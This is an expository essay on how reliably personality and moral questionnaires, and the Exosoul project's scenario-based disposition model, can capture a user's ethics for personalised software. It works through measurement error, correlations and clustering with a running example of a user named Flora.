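HEXACO is a model of personality with six broad traits, two of which often appear in work on moral character. Honesty-humility combines sincerity, fairness, modesty and lack of greed. Conscientiousness combines organisation, diligence, perfectionism and prudence. The standard questionnaires have 60 or 100 items. Respondents rate from 1 to 5 how much they agree with statements, typically that they wouldn't flatter a boss to get a pay rise, even if it would work (honesty-humility), or that they plan ahead to avoid a last-minute rush (conscientiousness). Some items are worded in the opposite direction, such as one about being willing to steal a million dollars if certain of never being caught. Researchers reverse the answers to these items, then average the answers for each trait.

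The Dark Triad consists of Machiavellianism, narcissism and psychopathy. Scales for these traits measure ordinary differences between people and do not diagnose disorders. The Dirty Dozen, a short version, has four items for each trait, which the respondent again answers from 1 to 5. The items include statements that she tends to manipulate people to get what she wants (Machiavellianism) and that she tends to want admiration (narcissism).

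Many of these items describe habits, but in the ones about flattery and theft, respondents predict what they would do. A system that treated a high Machiavellianism score as a moral preference might advise Flora to keep doing something she wants to stop.

### The error in one person's score

Psychologists usually treat a score as the sum of a true score and a random error. Reliability is then the share of the variance in scores that comes from differences in true scores, and the rest comes from error. The square root of that remainder, in the units of the original scale, is the standard error of measurement:

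standard error of measurement = SD × √(1 − reliability)

*Exosoul*, a study by Alfieri, Inverardi and colleagues that built ethical profiles of software users, reports a reliability of 0.63 for idealism among Italian students. The standard error is the square root of one minus the reliability, or about 0.61 standard deviations of the scores. If the errors follow a normal distribution, 95 per cent of scores fall within 1.96 standard errors of the true score, or about 1.2 standard deviations on either side.

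If Flora's idealism score were exactly average, that band would stretch from about the 12th percentile to the 88th. The system would have learned little more than that she is probably not extremely idealistic or extremely unidealistic.

Reliability depends on the people tested as well as on the questions. O'Boyle and Forsyth found reliabilities of 0.80 and 0.85 for the idealism scale in their two large samples. Alfieri and colleagues tested young people at one university, whose true scores may have differed less, so the same amount of error would take up a larger share of the variance. They had also added examples from the digital world to the items. Even with a reliability of 0.85, the standard error is about 0.36 points on the five-point scale, nearly as large as the 0.4-point change that turned Flora from an absolutist into an exceptionist.

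Longer scales are more reliable because random errors in separate answers partly cancel out. The original ten-item idealism scale had a reliability of 0.93 in *The Theory of Planned Behaviour doesn’t reveal ’attitude-behaviour’ gap?*, a study of environmental behaviour. A three-item psychopathy scale had a reliability of only 0.55 in *An Investigation of Situational and Dispositional Antecedents of Faking Intentions*, which gives a band of about 1.3 SD on either side of a person's score.

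*Test-retest reliability of the HEXACO-100* (Henry, Thielmann and colleagues, 2022) reports results from 416 people who took the questionnaire twice, about 13 days apart. Scores from the two sittings correlated at 0.89 for honesty-humility and 0.88 for conscientiousness. These are good results, but for a person with an average honesty-humility score, the 95 per cent band still runs from about the 26th percentile to the 74th.

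Single items were much less stable, with a median correlation of 0.65. The least stable, at 0.39, was a statement about not pretending to like someone in order to get favours. An item about stealing a million dollars reached 0.79, although it belongs to the same trait, honesty-humility. Henry and colleagues suspect that answers to the item about pretending depend on whom the respondent has in mind. Flora, for example, might think of a customer in September and of her landlord in October. They have not tested this explanation. The amount of variation in people's answers may also matter, since items on which people differed more tended to be more stable. When nearly everyone gives the same answer, small changes are enough to alter how respondents rank relative to one another.

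Most published reliabilities, including the 0.63 for idealism, are values of Cronbach's alpha, which is calculated from a single test rather than repeated ones. Alpha is roughly the average result of splitting the items into halves in every possible way and comparing the halves. Henry and colleagues argue that it can underestimate reliability, because it counts whatever is peculiar to one item as error even if the person answers that item consistently. The HEXACO scale for unconventionality, for example, had an alpha of 0.54 but a retest correlation of 0.78. The band around Flora's idealism may therefore be narrower than calculated, but finding out would require testing people twice.

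### What a correlation means for one person

Errors of measurement also make related things look less related. The attenuation formula gives the size of the effect:

observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of first measure × reliability of second measure)

In Alfieri and colleagues' study, reliability was 0.68 for honesty-humility and 0.66 for their scale of privacy violations, which had items such as using a friend's photo without permission. Even if the true scores were perfectly correlated, the observed correlation would be only about 0.67 (the square root of 0.68 × 0.66), and the honesty score would explain 45 per cent of the variance in reported privacy violations.

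Researchers often use the formula in reverse. An observed correlation of 0.20 between these two scales would suggest a true correlation of 0.30. The corrected figure may interest a psychologist studying how honesty and respect for privacy are connected, but it doesn't improve the system's predictions, because the system has only Flora's imprecise scores. The formula is also accurate only if the errors in the two measures are unrelated. If Flora filled in both questionnaires on an evening when she felt unusually guilty, the shared error could make the correlation too high.

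To see what a correlation means for an individual, suppose that the system predicts only whether Flora is in the upper or lower half of the population on some outcome. It puts her in the same half as her questionnaire score. If both variables follow a normal distribution and r is the correlation between them, the chance of being right is

1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

with the angle in radians. The formula has a geometrical explanation. Draw the two variables as arrows from one point, with an angle between them whose cosine is r, and represent each person by another arrow in a random direction. A person is above the median on a variable if her arrow points to the same side as that variable's arrow. The two variables disagree about her only if she falls in one of two wedges, each as wide as the angle between their arrows. With no correlation, the arrows are at right angles and the wedges fill half the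 circle. As the correlation rises, the wedges shrink.

| Correlation | Variance explained | Placed in the correct half |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% | 50% |
| 0.22 | 5% | 57% |
| 0.30 | 9% | 60% |
| 0.50 | 25% | 67% |
| 0.67 | 45% | 73% |

A correlation of 0.30 therefore gives only ten more correct answers in a hundred than tossing a coin. Even if the underlying relation were perfect, as in the last example, measuring it with those two scales would put more than a quarter of people in the wrong half.

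A person's scores on two questionnaires about almost the same subject can conflict nearly as often. O'Boyle and Forsyth found a correlation of 0.53 between idealism and the care scale of the Moral Foundations Questionnaire, which both concern harm to others. On the same assumptions, about a third of people would score in the upper half on one and the lower half on the other.

These percentages are averages, and predictions are better for people with extreme scores. With a correlation of 0.30, someone two standard deviations above average on the questionnaire has about a 74 per cent chance of being in the upper half on the outcome, while someone just above the median has little more than an even chance. A system could give its opinion only when a score is extreme, but most users would then get no opinion.

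### General attitudes and single acts

Even if Flora sincerely values honesty and the scale measures this well, her score may not predict what she does about Marek's letter, which also involves friendship, his debts and her dread of an argument. In the 1970s, the psychologists Icek Ajzen and Martin Fishbein argued that an attitude predicts behaviour best when both are equally specific about the action, its target, the context and the time. By this standard, a question about writing a misleading reference for a friend this month would match her decision much better than a question about honesty.

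According to Van den Berg and colleagues, a general value influences what a person does only if the person notices that it applies, judges what it requires, forms an intention to act on it and carries the intention out. They imagine a civil servant who ranks fairness above loyalty and would refuse to bend the rules for a friend. If that friend and a stranger were drowning and he could save only one, he would presumably save the friend rather than choose at random. One value can also support opposite acts. Concern for others might lead one man to break the speed limit while driving his sick mother to hospital, and another to keep to the limit to protect people on the road.

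Among Dutch respondents, concern for care and fairness had no detectable relation to self-reported volunteering or informal care for others. In a separate survey of 1,396 people, four general values, including fairness and group loyalty, explained a further 1.3 to 2.7 per cent of the variance in reported compliance with Covid-19 rules, after accounting for age, sex and education.

The third study compared how well general values and values about animals predicted what people ate. For how often people ate meat substitutes, the general score had a standardised coefficient of 0.07 and the animal-welfare score had one of 0.23. (A standardised coefficient is the expected change in the outcome, in standard deviations, when a score rises by one standard deviation and the other predictors stay the same.) Adding the animal-welfare score raised the variance explained from 5.2 to 9.9 per cent. However,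 its coefficient for the number of days on which people ate chicken was only −0.07. Asking specifically about animals helped to predict the use of meat substitutes, but people who care about animals may still eat chicken because they like it or live with someone who cooks it.

Another remedy is to predict the average of many acts. Seymour Epstein's studies from 1979 onwards showed that a person's behaviour on one day poorly predicts their behaviour on another, but that averages over many days are much more stable. Averaging partly cancels out chance influences on each occasion, just as it does with errors in single questionnaire items.

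An invented example shows how much this can help. Suppose that an honesty score correlates at 0.20 with each of ten acts, such as returning extra change or admitting a mistake, and that the acts also correlate at 0.20 with one another. The score then correlates at 0.38 with the total of all ten. Adding more such acts raises this correlation towards 0.45.

This is useful for an employer who wants to know how honest someone will be over a year, but Flora wants advice about one letter. A predicted total can be right even if half the predictions about individual acts are wrong. Flora could score high on honesty because she returns change, pays her taxes and admits mistakes, and still make an exception for references.

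### Flattering answers

People also describe themselves as better than they are, which psychologists call socially desirable responding. *What If Applicants Fake Their Responses?*, a paper on tests for job applicants, distinguishes self-deception, in which people believe their flattering answers, from impression management, in which they distort their answers on purpose. Faking pushes scores on desirable traits towards the top of the scale, where honest and dishonest applicants are hard to tell apart.

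The traditional way to catch fakers is to include statements that are too good to be true, such as "I never swear", and to assume that anyone who agrees with many of them is lying. But some people really don't swear, and *Can People With Higher Versus Lower Scores on Impression Management or Self-Monitoring* reviews research showing that these scales often fail to detect faking and partly measure genuine personality. Lowering a person's honesty score for claiming to be unusually well behaved could therefore penalise the people who deserve a high score. In *Revisiting the balanced inventory of desirable responding*, Dåderman, Eriksson and colleagues (2026) say it is still debated whether desirable responding is distortion or a real trait.

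A user of a moral advisory system has less reason to fake than a job applicant, because false answers would get her worse advice. She has more reason to fake if an employer or a landlord can see her profile. Keeping the profile private does not prevent self-deception. If Flora has forgotten the two misleading references, she may sincerely deny that she would ever write one.

A flattering answer will mislead a system that is forecasting a person's conduct, but it may be useful for predicting her considered preferences, since people tend to exaggerate the qualities they admire in themselves. She might also be exaggerating qualities that other people admire, and the score alone is not enough to distinguish the two.

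### Loaded words and different readings

People can flatter themselves more easily when a questionnaire uses words that sound good. Donati, Gozzano and colleagues (2026), in *Individual ethics and dispositions in the digital world*, object that many of Schwartz's terms are not purely descriptive. "Benevolence" sounds good even without an account of what it requires, so people may endorse the word without endorsing any particular conduct. Donati and colleagues prefer to ask what someone would do in a concrete situation and why.

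The objection is strongest when a designer reads one rating in isolation. If almost everyone rates benevolence highly, the designer learns little from Flora's 6 out of 7. Her ratings may still be informative when compared with one another, and researchers can subtract her average rating from each to see which values she puts first. But if she gives loyalty and honesty a 6 each, the survey doesn't help with Marek's request, which sets one against the other.

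Scenario questions can contain loaded wording too. Donati and colleagues point out that the scenario questionnaire they favour uses "biased" words such as "steal" and "messy line". Researchers revising the older instruments have also tried to remove such wording. When O'Boyle and Forsyth shortened the Ethics Position Questionnaire, they dropped an item about "rigidly codifying" an ethical position, partly because the phrase was loaded.

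People in different countries may also understand the same items differently. Researchers can check whether answers to items meant to measure the same thing correlate in each country. According to *Understanding and assessing personality across cultures*, a review of personality measures, the five groups of items in the original Moral Foundations Questionnaire did not emerge in a study of 27 countries. Other studies did find them, including several from Brazil, New Zealand and Turkey cited in *Moral Foundations Questionnaire and Moral Foundations Sacredness Scale*, though the model sometimes fitted the answers poorly. The questionnaire's 2023 revision did better across 19 countries. The revision still had no validated German version in March 2026, when Musa, Müller and Hopp (2026) published their plan to test one on about 1,200 people, *Validation of the moral foundations questionnaire-2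 (MFQ-2) in Germany*.

The Oxford scale has had similar trouble. Ambrasė and colleagues made a new German translation because an earlier one's structure had not held up across groups. In their version, answers to the items about giving a kidney and sacrificing a leg to save a life correlated more strongly than the scale's two-part structure could explain.

Such differences matter most when a profile compares the user with other people. Nearly three-quarters of the volunteers whose answers produced O'Boyle and Forsyth's medians lived in the United States. If Flora took the questionnaire in Italian and scored just below 3.6, the system might label her unidealistic because of how a translator had translated "harm".

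### The case for the questionnaires

People who know the respondent tend to agree somewhat with her answers. Henry and colleagues cite data from 2,863 pairs of people in which self-ratings correlated with the other person's ratings at 0.46 for honesty-humility and 0.52 for conscientiousness. Correlations this large would be unlikely if people mostly invented their self-descriptions, though a friend may share Flora's illusions about herself.

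Moral questionnaires can also predict judgements about cases when both cover the same subject. In Ambrasė and colleagues' study, scores for impartial beneficence correlated at 0.54 with judgements on dilemmas about self-sacrifice and impartiality, and scores for instrumental harm correlated at 0.64, in the expected direction, with judgements on dilemmas about sacrificing others. By the formula for medians, these scores would place about 68 and 72 per cent of people in the correct half. Participants answered the statements and the dilemmas in one sitting, so a wish to be consistent may explain some of the agreement. The dilemmas also asked for judgements rather than action.

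Speed is another argument for questionnaires. Half of Henry and colleagues' participants finished all 100 items in less than 12 minutes. *Beyond Sacrificial Harm* explains that it uses short statements because it would have needed a very large number of detailed scenarios to cover the same range of situations. It treats a person's score as strong but defeasible evidence about the considerations behind her judgements in particular cases.

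A designer could use the scores in that way. If Flora scored very high on honesty-humility, the system could start by assuming that she would rather not mislead an employer. It should drop that assumption as soon as she said that friends come first in a case like Marek's.

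## Building a profile from traits, then from scenarios: the Exosoul project

Researchers based mainly at the University of L'Aquila, in Italy, have tried to build moral profiles, first from trait scales and then from scenario questions. Their project, Exosoul, aims to build a "software exoskeleton", a program that manages a person's interactions with websites, apps and devices according to her own ethics. In 2026 the team still described the finished program as future work, so the published studies concern the profile it would need.

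### Personal ethics within the law

In the design that Alfieri and colleagues published in 2022, a new user fills in a questionnaire and the software gives her a default profile. When a website or app raises an ethical question, a go-between program passes it to a reasoning program, which answers it from the profile. The go-between then fills in the form or acts on the answer. The user confirms or corrects its choices, and her corrections gradually turn the default profile into her own.

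The software would follow her ethics only within fixed limits that are the same for every user. The team uses the philosopher Luciano Floridi's distinction between hard and soft ethics. Hard ethics concerns the rights and duties that shape the law, and sometimes challenge it. Soft ethics concerns what people should do beyond complying with the law. In Exosoul, hard ethics sets the limits, and the profile is used only within them. A railway's website must protect passengers' data whatever a passenger thinks about privacy, but she can decide whether to pay extra to offset the carbon from her journey. Donati and colleagues give other examples of soft ethics, such as whether to switch off an ad blocker for an independent newspaper, or whether to offer an earlier place in a queue to a man in a wheelchair.

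They also broaden Floridi's term "soft ethics" to include any lawful choice a person makes according to her own priorities, whether or not anyone else would admire it. The software would follow each user's values equally closely, even if two users had opposite values. The team accepts this as a drawback and compares the approach to a free press, which people can value without approving of everything it prints.

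Under this division, how much a profile matters depends largely on the law. If the law in Flora's country forbids misleading references, the software would refuse to write the one Marek wants and wouldn't need to know anything about her. If the law leaves the matter to her, the software's decision depends entirely on her profile.

### Seven scores, two groups

The 2022 study tried to create the default profiles. Its participants, 330 students at L'Aquila with an average age of about 20, spent about 15 minutes on an online questionnaire. The questionnaire measured idealism, relativism, honesty-humility, conscientiousness, Machiavellianism and narcissism with scales described in the previous section. It also measured a seventh trait, normativism, which is the view that values come from external norms and ideals. One of the three normativism items stated that maintaining law and order is a government's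 most important duty.

Alfieri and colleagues converted each score to its distance from the average, in standard deviations. They removed 13 students with extreme values and looked for groups with similar scores among the remaining 317. Each student can be pictured as a point in a seven-dimensional space, where students who answered alike lie close together. The researchers first used Ward's method, which starts with every student in a separate group and repeatedly merges the two groups whose merger adds least to the spread within groups, until only one group remains. The order of the mergers suggested stopping at two groups. They then used k-means, which placed two centres among the points, assigned each student to the nearer centre, moved each centre to the average of its students, and repeated the last two steps until no student changed group.

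One group had 210 students and the other 107. The larger group scored higher on average in idealism, honesty-humility and conscientiousness, and lower in relativism, Machiavellianism and narcissism, so the team called its members "virtuous" and the others "opportunist". The groups did not differ detectably in normativism.

The groups differ less in moral outlook than these labels suggest. In the published statistics, group membership accounts for about 49 per cent of the variance in honesty-humility, 45 per cent in narcissism and 36 per cent in Machiavellianism, but only 12 per cent in idealism and 6 per cent in relativism, the two scales that most directly measure views about right and wrong. The "ethical profile" mostly separates students who describe themselves as modest and straightforward from students who admit to manipulating people and wanting admiration.

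The groups also overlap. The silhouette value measures separation by comparing a person's average distance from members of her own group with her average distance from members of the nearest other group. It is close to 1 when the groups are compact and far apart, and close to 0 when people lie on the border between groups. Here it was 0.3, which the team considered acceptable.

The published group averages imply that a student with exactly average scores on all seven scales counts as virtuous. If her honesty-humility score alone fell by 0.56 standard deviations, she would count as an opportunist. Chance errors of that size are common, because the standard error on the shortened honesty scale was about 0.57.

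The team also tried four groups, because the theory behind the idealism and relativism scales describes four types of moral thinker. K-means produces however many groups the user specifies, and in this case the groups were 86 "legalists", 79 "sensible" students, 77 "opportunists" and 75 "virtuous" ones. In a preprint, Alfieri and colleagues matched each group to one of the four types. The "sensible" students, for example, were supposed to be low in both idealism and relativism.

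The four groups match the four types only loosely. The "sensible" students' idealism was almost exactly average. Idealism and relativism, which define the four types, differed less between the groups than any of the other five scores. The groups' names are also doubtful, since the "virtuous" students scored slightly higher than the "legalists" on the law-and-order scale. The published paper dropped the one-to-one match and called the four groups a work in progress.

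### What the 98 per cent measures

Alfieri and colleagues report that a further analysis assigned 98.7 per cent of students to the correct group of the two. When the analysis classified students who had not been used to derive the classification rule, the figure was 98.1 per cent. Both figures measure how often students were assigned to the correct group, not how well the profile predicted their behaviour.

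The figure measures only how well the seven scores predict which of two groups a student belongs to, and the researchers had used those same scores to form the groups. Dividing people at 170 centimetres into "tall" and "short" and then predicting the label from their height would give just as good a result. Testing the prediction on students left out of the training data does not solve this problem, because the clustering that produced their labels had already included them.

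Geometry also gives a reason to expect near-perfect agreement. With two centres, k-means in effect draws a flat border halfway between them, and the later analysis also fits a flat border. The agreement would probably be high even if the students' data formed a single cloud with no natural division.

### How well the groups predicted behaviour

The same questionnaire contained ten questions about conduct, which students answered from "never" to "always". Three were about violating privacy, three about infringing copyright (such as using software without a licence), and four about caution (such as reading a website's privacy policy before registering). Opportunists reported more violations of both kinds and less caution, and each difference was statistically significant.

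The paper gives an F value for each difference but no variance explained. F compares the variation between groups with the variation within them, and one can convert it:

variance explained = F × (groups − 1) / [F × (groups − 1) + people − groups]

For privacy violation in the two-group version, F was 26.09, so the result is 26.09 / (26.09 + 315), or 7.6 per cent. The table gives the other results. It also gives the chance that a randomly chosen opportunist reports more of the behaviour than a randomly chosen virtuous student, or less in the case of caution.

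| Behaviour | Variance explained, two groups | Opportunist does worse than a virtuous student | Variance explained, four groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Privacy violation | 7.6% | 67% of pairs | 7.4% |
| Copyright infringement | 8.7% | 68% of pairs | 8.3% |
| Caution | 2.0% | 58% of pairs | 3.5% |

The percentages of pairs are estimated from the difference between the group averages. On privacy violation, the averages were 0.58 apart, and students typically differed from their own group's average by about 0.96, so the gap was about 0.61 of a standard deviation. If scores in both groups are normally distributed, the opportunist has the higher score in two pairs out of three, compared with one in two if the groups did not differ. The estimate is rough because answers to three questions on a five-point scale will not be exactly normally distributed.

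The original tables label the number in brackets after each average "SD", for standard deviation, which could mislead readers about how far apart the groups are. The numbers fit standard errors instead. A standard error describes the uncertainty of a group's average and equals the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. For privacy violation, the numbers are 0.066 and 0.093. If these were standard deviations, the two groups would be more than seven standard deviations apart, the scores of opportunists and virtuous students would hardly overlap, and F would be above 4,000. Multiplying 0.066 by the square root of 210, or 0.093 by the square root of 107, gives 0.96 both times, a sensible spread for scores that the team had scaled to have a standard deviation of 1.

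Even the modest percentages may be too high, because students reported their traits and their conduct within the same 15 minutes. A student who is candid about manipulating people is likely to be candid about using unlicensed software, and one who wants to look good can play down both. This would produce a link between the groups and the reported behaviour even if both kinds of student behaved the same way. Records of what students had copied or shared would avoid this problem, but the study had none.

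The study may also have underestimated the relation with behaviour, because the behaviour scales were short and imprecise. Sorting people into two groups also ignores the differences within each group, so the seven scores might have predicted more if the team had used them directly. Alfieri and colleagues planned to try this with machine learning. The clustering did not use the behaviour questions, so there was little risk of overfitting to them.

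The choice of behaviours is also a problem, because using software without a licence is generally illegal, as are some violations of other people's privacy. By the project's own rules, these matters belong largely to hard ethics, where the exoskeleton would ignore the user's preferences. Of the behaviours, caution depends most clearly on personal choice, and the two-group profile explained 2 per cent of its variance.

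### Why the team gave up on traits

The 2022 paper called its findings very promising. A year later, *Ethical Preferences in the Digital World* (Alfieri, Donati et al., 2023) said the earlier questionnaire had "poor predictive powers" and gave this as the main reason for replacing it. The new team, which included only Costanza Alfieri from the 2022 paper, had concluded that calling someone idealistic or Machiavellian was neither necessary nor sufficient for knowing how that person would act in a particular situation.

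They also disliked the moral judgement in labels such as "opportunist", which fits poorly with software that is supposed to respect its user's ethics, whatever they are.

*Leveraging Privacy Profiles to Empower Users in the Digital Society*, a 2022 paper from the same project, did find generic questions suitable for the narrower task of sorting users into privacy profiles and recommending settings, using a fitness dataset. Its questions and predictions both concerned privacy, whereas the abandoned profiles were supposed to use idealism and narcissism to predict a user's answer to whatever a website might ask.

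### Thirteen situations and four reasons

The new questionnaire describes thirteen everyday situations and asks whether the respondent would do a particular thing in each. In one, she is about to leave a post office when the queue machine breaks down. A messy line is forming, and a clerk starts writing numbered cards by hand. The question is whether she would stop and help. In another, she passes a private park full of ripe fruit when the gate is open and nobody is around, and the question is whether she would go in and steal some.

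After each yes or no, she rates from 1 to 5 how much each of four reasons weighed in her choice:

- the possible consequences for others
- the possible consequences for herself
- her personal experiences
- respect for the law

The first two reasons concern consequences, and the last two concern rules that she has drawn from her own life or that society enforces. The team wanted to cover the main concerns of ethical theory without favoring any one theory. They also designed some situations to bring out a particular reason, such as concern for others in the post office situation and respect for the law in the fruit tree situation.

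Asking for reasons is an improvement on counting choices. Two people may both leave the fruit alone, one because she respects property and the other because she is afraid of a dog. Without the dog, they might choose differently. The ratings may reveal that difference, though a person who has just given an answer may also pick reasons that make it look good.

Of the 122 people who took part in the trial, 88 completed the questionnaire, taking 26 minutes on average. The researchers concluded that the situations brought out the intended reasons, but their evidence is weaker than this suggests. The 76 people who refused the fruit rated respect for the law at 4.04 on average, but they rated personal experience almost as high, at 4.01. In another situation, the respondent learns of a lie that damages an acquaintance's reputation and must decide whether to tell her. The 14 people who would keep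 quiet supposedly chose this mainly because of the consequences for themselves, but they rated that reason at 4.36 and personal experience at 4.43.

Participants rated personal experience highly in all five situations where the paper reports it, with averages between 4.0 and 4.7, whether or not they would tell about the lie. Alfieri and colleagues first call this unsurprising, since everyone's experience affects their choices, but acknowledge in their conclusion that it makes the rating uninformative. If nearly everyone rates a reason 4 or 5, a system learns little about Flora from her 4. The researchers proposed replacing personal experience with two other reasons, how gratifying the choice is and how it makes the person look to others.

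Many of the choices also did little to distinguish respondents. In the five situations for which the paper gives numbers, between 70 and 83 of the 88 respondents chose the same answer. For example, 83 would not use a loophole in a computer system to improve their own exam grades, and 78 would not donate to Wikipedia. Always guessing the majority answer in these five situations would have been right 87 per cent of the time. A personal profile would have to predict answers more accurately than that to be worth the 26 minutes, and the paper does not test whether it could. The other eight situations may have divided people more evenly.

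The researchers asked about "behavioural inclinations", meaning what a person would do, so a yes or no answer is a forecast of the respondent's own conduct. They say such preferences are usually intuitions, influenced partly by what people think is expected of them. They did not ask what a respondent would favour after more thought, or whether she approved of her own answer.

### From answers to dispositions

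The thirteen answers are of little use unless they also apply to new situations. To extend them, the team turned to the philosophy of dispositions. A disposition is a property that appears only in certain conditions. A glass is fragile even if it never breaks, because it would break if dropped on a hard floor. Similarly, a person may be helpful even while alone at home, because she would help if somebody needed it.

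*On Representing Humans' Soft-Ethics Preferences As Dispositions* (Donati, Assadi and colleagues, 2024) presented an early version of the model. It put situations in the same category if they involved the same reasons. With four reasons, each either involved or not, there are 16 categories. A preference learned from one situation would then apply to every other situation in its category.

Before storing a preference, the software had to check that the answer made sense. The 2024 paper assumes that a function it calls an "oracle" can do this, and leaves that function for later work. In its examples, the oracle accepts the answers of someone who helps the clerk and rates the consequences for others at 4, and of someone who walks away and rates them at 1. It rejects the answers of someone who walks away but rates the consequences at 4.

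The rejected person may have misread the question, or he may have felt that he ought to help and admitted that he wouldn't. In the second case, he would be acting against his own values. An advisor would need that information, but the oracle would discard his answer.

In 2026, Donati and colleagues replaced the oracle with a formula and the 16 categories with more detailed descriptions. The new model has three parts. The first is a setting, written as a list of true-or-false statements. For the fruit trees, these include "private property", "no one observing" and "presence of desirable object". The second is the available actions, here taking the fruit or leaving it. The third is a set of scores from 1 to 5, which the designer assigns to each action for each of the four reasons. The reasons are now in a different order, and "social norms" has replaced respect for the law. Taking the fruit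 gets 1 for consequences for others, 4 for consequences for oneself, 1 for compliance with social norms and 3 for compliance with personal experience, written (1, 4, 1, 3). Leaving it gets (5, 2, 5, 4).

A disposition links a setting and a set of scored actions to the one action that the user would choose. The software works it out as follows. The user chooses an action and rates her four reasons, and the software compares her ratings with the designer's scores for that action. For each reason it takes the smaller of the two numbers and adds these up, then does the same with the larger numbers and divides:

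similarity = sum of the smaller numbers / sum of the larger numbers

Identical ratings give 1. If the result is above a threshold, which the paper sets at 0.7 in its example, the software stores the disposition. Otherwise it stores nothing. The paper's imaginary fruit thief passes, but its imaginary helper at the post office, who appears earlier in the same paper, would fail the same test:

| Action | Designer's scores | User's ratings | Similarity |
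|---|---|---|---|
| Take the fruit | 1, 4, 1, 3 | 1, 5, 1, 5 | 9/12 = 0.75 |
| Help the clerk | 5, 2, 4, 1 | 5, 2, 2, 5 | 10/16 = 0.63 |

Donati and colleagues present the helper as someone whose answer should carry over to similar situations. She cares a great deal about the effect on other people, and her high rating for personal experience suggests she expects to find helping rewarding. But with a threshold of 0.7, the software would learn nothing from her answer. Someone who rated every reason at 3 without thinking would score 0.60, almost as high as she does.

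The threshold is adjustable and the designer's scores are only illustrations, so a single failure doesn't refute the model. The average ratings of the 76 people who refused the fruit in 2023 would pass at about 0.76, if respect for the law counts as a social norm. But individuals varied widely around those averages, and many may have fallen below the threshold.

Changing the threshold would not settle what the test should measure. The test counts an answer as consistent if the user sees the action roughly as the designer does. A retired postal worker might help the clerk purely because she remembers doing that job. Her reasons would be coherent, but the software would discard them because they differ from the designer's. When an answer does pass, the software stores the designer's scores, not the user's. Under the paper's method, designers can make separate scores for different users, but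 they would then need to know how each user sees each action, which is what the questionnaire was meant to find out.

### Acting in a new situation

Once the software has stored some dispositions, it can look for one that matches the user's present situation. An exact match is easy to handle, but most situations will be new. The paper deliberately leaves open what the software should do then. It could do nothing, choose at random, or use the stored case whose setting differs from the present one in the fewest true-or-false statements.

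Donati and colleagues illustrate this with a digital assistant that manages a user's place in a queue. The assistant can swap her place with that of a person in a wheelchair or leave the order unchanged. The user has never answered a question about this choice, but in a similar setting, with similarly scored actions, she once chose an action that resembled swapping, so the assistant swaps.

The result depends heavily on how the designer describes the cases. Suppose Flora has told the software that she would help the clerk, and then Marek asks for his letter. If the designer lists "someone needs help" for both cases, the software may predict that Flora would help Marek by writing what he wants. If the list also includes "a third person relies on what I write", the two cases become less similar. But counting differences gives every statement the same weight, so this one would matter no more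 than whether the conversation took place indoors. One way to deal with this is to use a model that learns the weights from a person's choices.

A disposition may fail to show itself. A fragile glass wrapped in packing, for example, doesn't break when someone drops it. Donati and colleagues hope to avoid such exceptions by including every relevant condition in the description of the setting. That may be possible for a glass, but for Flora the description would have to cover her dread of arguments, how long she has known Marek, and whether he rings late in the evening.

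### Do people act alike in similar situations?

The model works only if a person who helps in one situation tends to help in similar ones, which the 2026 paper assumes. It concedes that this could be false, but argues that, "lacking evidence to the contrary", people generally still regard a helpful person as helpful even if she has sometimes acted selfishly. The paper presumes that something interfered with her natural disposition on those occasions.

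This defence makes the assumption very hard to test, because whenever Flora fails to help, one can say that she is helpful but something got in the way. To avoid circular reasoning, one would need evidence of the interference other than her failure to help. And if interference is common, knowing that Flora is helpful underneath is no use for predicting what she will do.

There is also some evidence to the contrary. Epstein, for example, found that a person's behaviour on one day is a poor guide to their behaviour on another. The 2026 paper gives the example that a few people who would otherwise leave the fruit alone might take some if part of it has already fallen and is rotting on the ground. The two situations differ in one detail, so a system that looked for the closest stored case would treat them as nearly identical.

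The 2023 trial allows a rough check of the earlier version, which applied a preference from one situation to a whole category. The researchers designed the Wikipedia situation to test how people respond to consequences for themselves, and they interpreted the situation about the damaging lie in the same way. In both, saying yes means accepting some cost or awkwardness for someone else's benefit. Seventy-four of the 88 respondents would tell the person about the lie, but only ten would give money to Wikipedia, so at least 64 people, nearly three-quarters of the respondents, said yes to the first and no to the second. Using their answer in one situation to predict their answer in the other would have given the wrong result.

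A supporter of the model could reasonably reply that the two situations aren't similar, because one involves an acquaintance and the other a website. The more detailed settings of 2026 could record that difference. But the designer must decide which situations are similar before seeing the answers. Otherwise "similar" will mean "situations in which people answered alike", and the assumption will be true by definition.

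The obvious experiment would be to test whether a person's profile predicts held-back answers better than the majority answer does. Even the 88 completed questionnaires would be enough for a first attempt. The 2026 paper reports no experiment and states that its authors generated and analysed no data.

In 2023 the team said a survey on a larger sample, comparable to that of 2022, was already under way. Neither the 2024 nor the 2026 paper gives any results from it. The abstract of Costanza Alfieri's doctoral thesis, *Ethics and Privacy in the Age of AI* (2025), describes both questionnaires as tools for a personalised ethical filter that reflects users' values in real time, but gives no figures on how well either predicts what a user would choose.

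## Learning a person's priorities from choices between cases

Exosoul's simplest rule for a new situation counts how many details differ between it and each stored case, giving every detail the same weight. Another method infers how much each detail matters to a person from her choices. She picks one case from each of many pairs, and software estimates the weights that best reproduce her choices. She never has to say how many extra years of life for one patient would outweigh another patient's having a child to look after, a question few people could answer.

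### Finding the weights

Suppose two patients need the same kidney. A designer describes each patient by a list of numbers, such as the years of life the transplant would add and the number of people who depend on the patient. The model multiplies each number by a weight and adds up the results to give the patient a score. The probability that the user picks patient A over patient B depends on the difference between their scores:

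P(A) = 1/(1 + exp(−w·(xA − xB)))

Here xA and xB are the two lists and w is the list of weights. The dot means multiplying each difference by its weight and adding the results. The probability is one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's score rises further above B's.

Suppose Flora's weights are 0.1 per year of life gained and 0.8 per dependant. Patient A would gain ten more years than patient B but has one fewer dependant. A's score is therefore higher by 0.1 × 10 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.2, and the model predicts that Flora would pick A with probability 1/(1 + exp(−0.2)), or about 0.55.

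The ratio of the weights shows her priorities, with one dependant counting as much as eight years of life. How consistently she applies those priorities is reflected in the size of the weights. If the weights were 1 and 8, one dependant would still count as much as eight years, but the probability that she picks A would rise to 0.88.

To find the weights, the software tries out values and calculates how probable they make the answers Flora gave. Suppose she picks A in the pair above and, in another pair, prefers a patient with one more dependant to a patient who would gain five more years. Weights of 0.1 per year and 0.8 per dependant give these two answers probabilities of 0.550 and 0.574, which multiply to 0.316. Lowering the weight per dependant to 0.3 changes the probabilities to 0.668 and 0.450 and the product to 0.301, so the original weights fit slightly better. The software keeps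 adjusting the weights until it can't raise the product.

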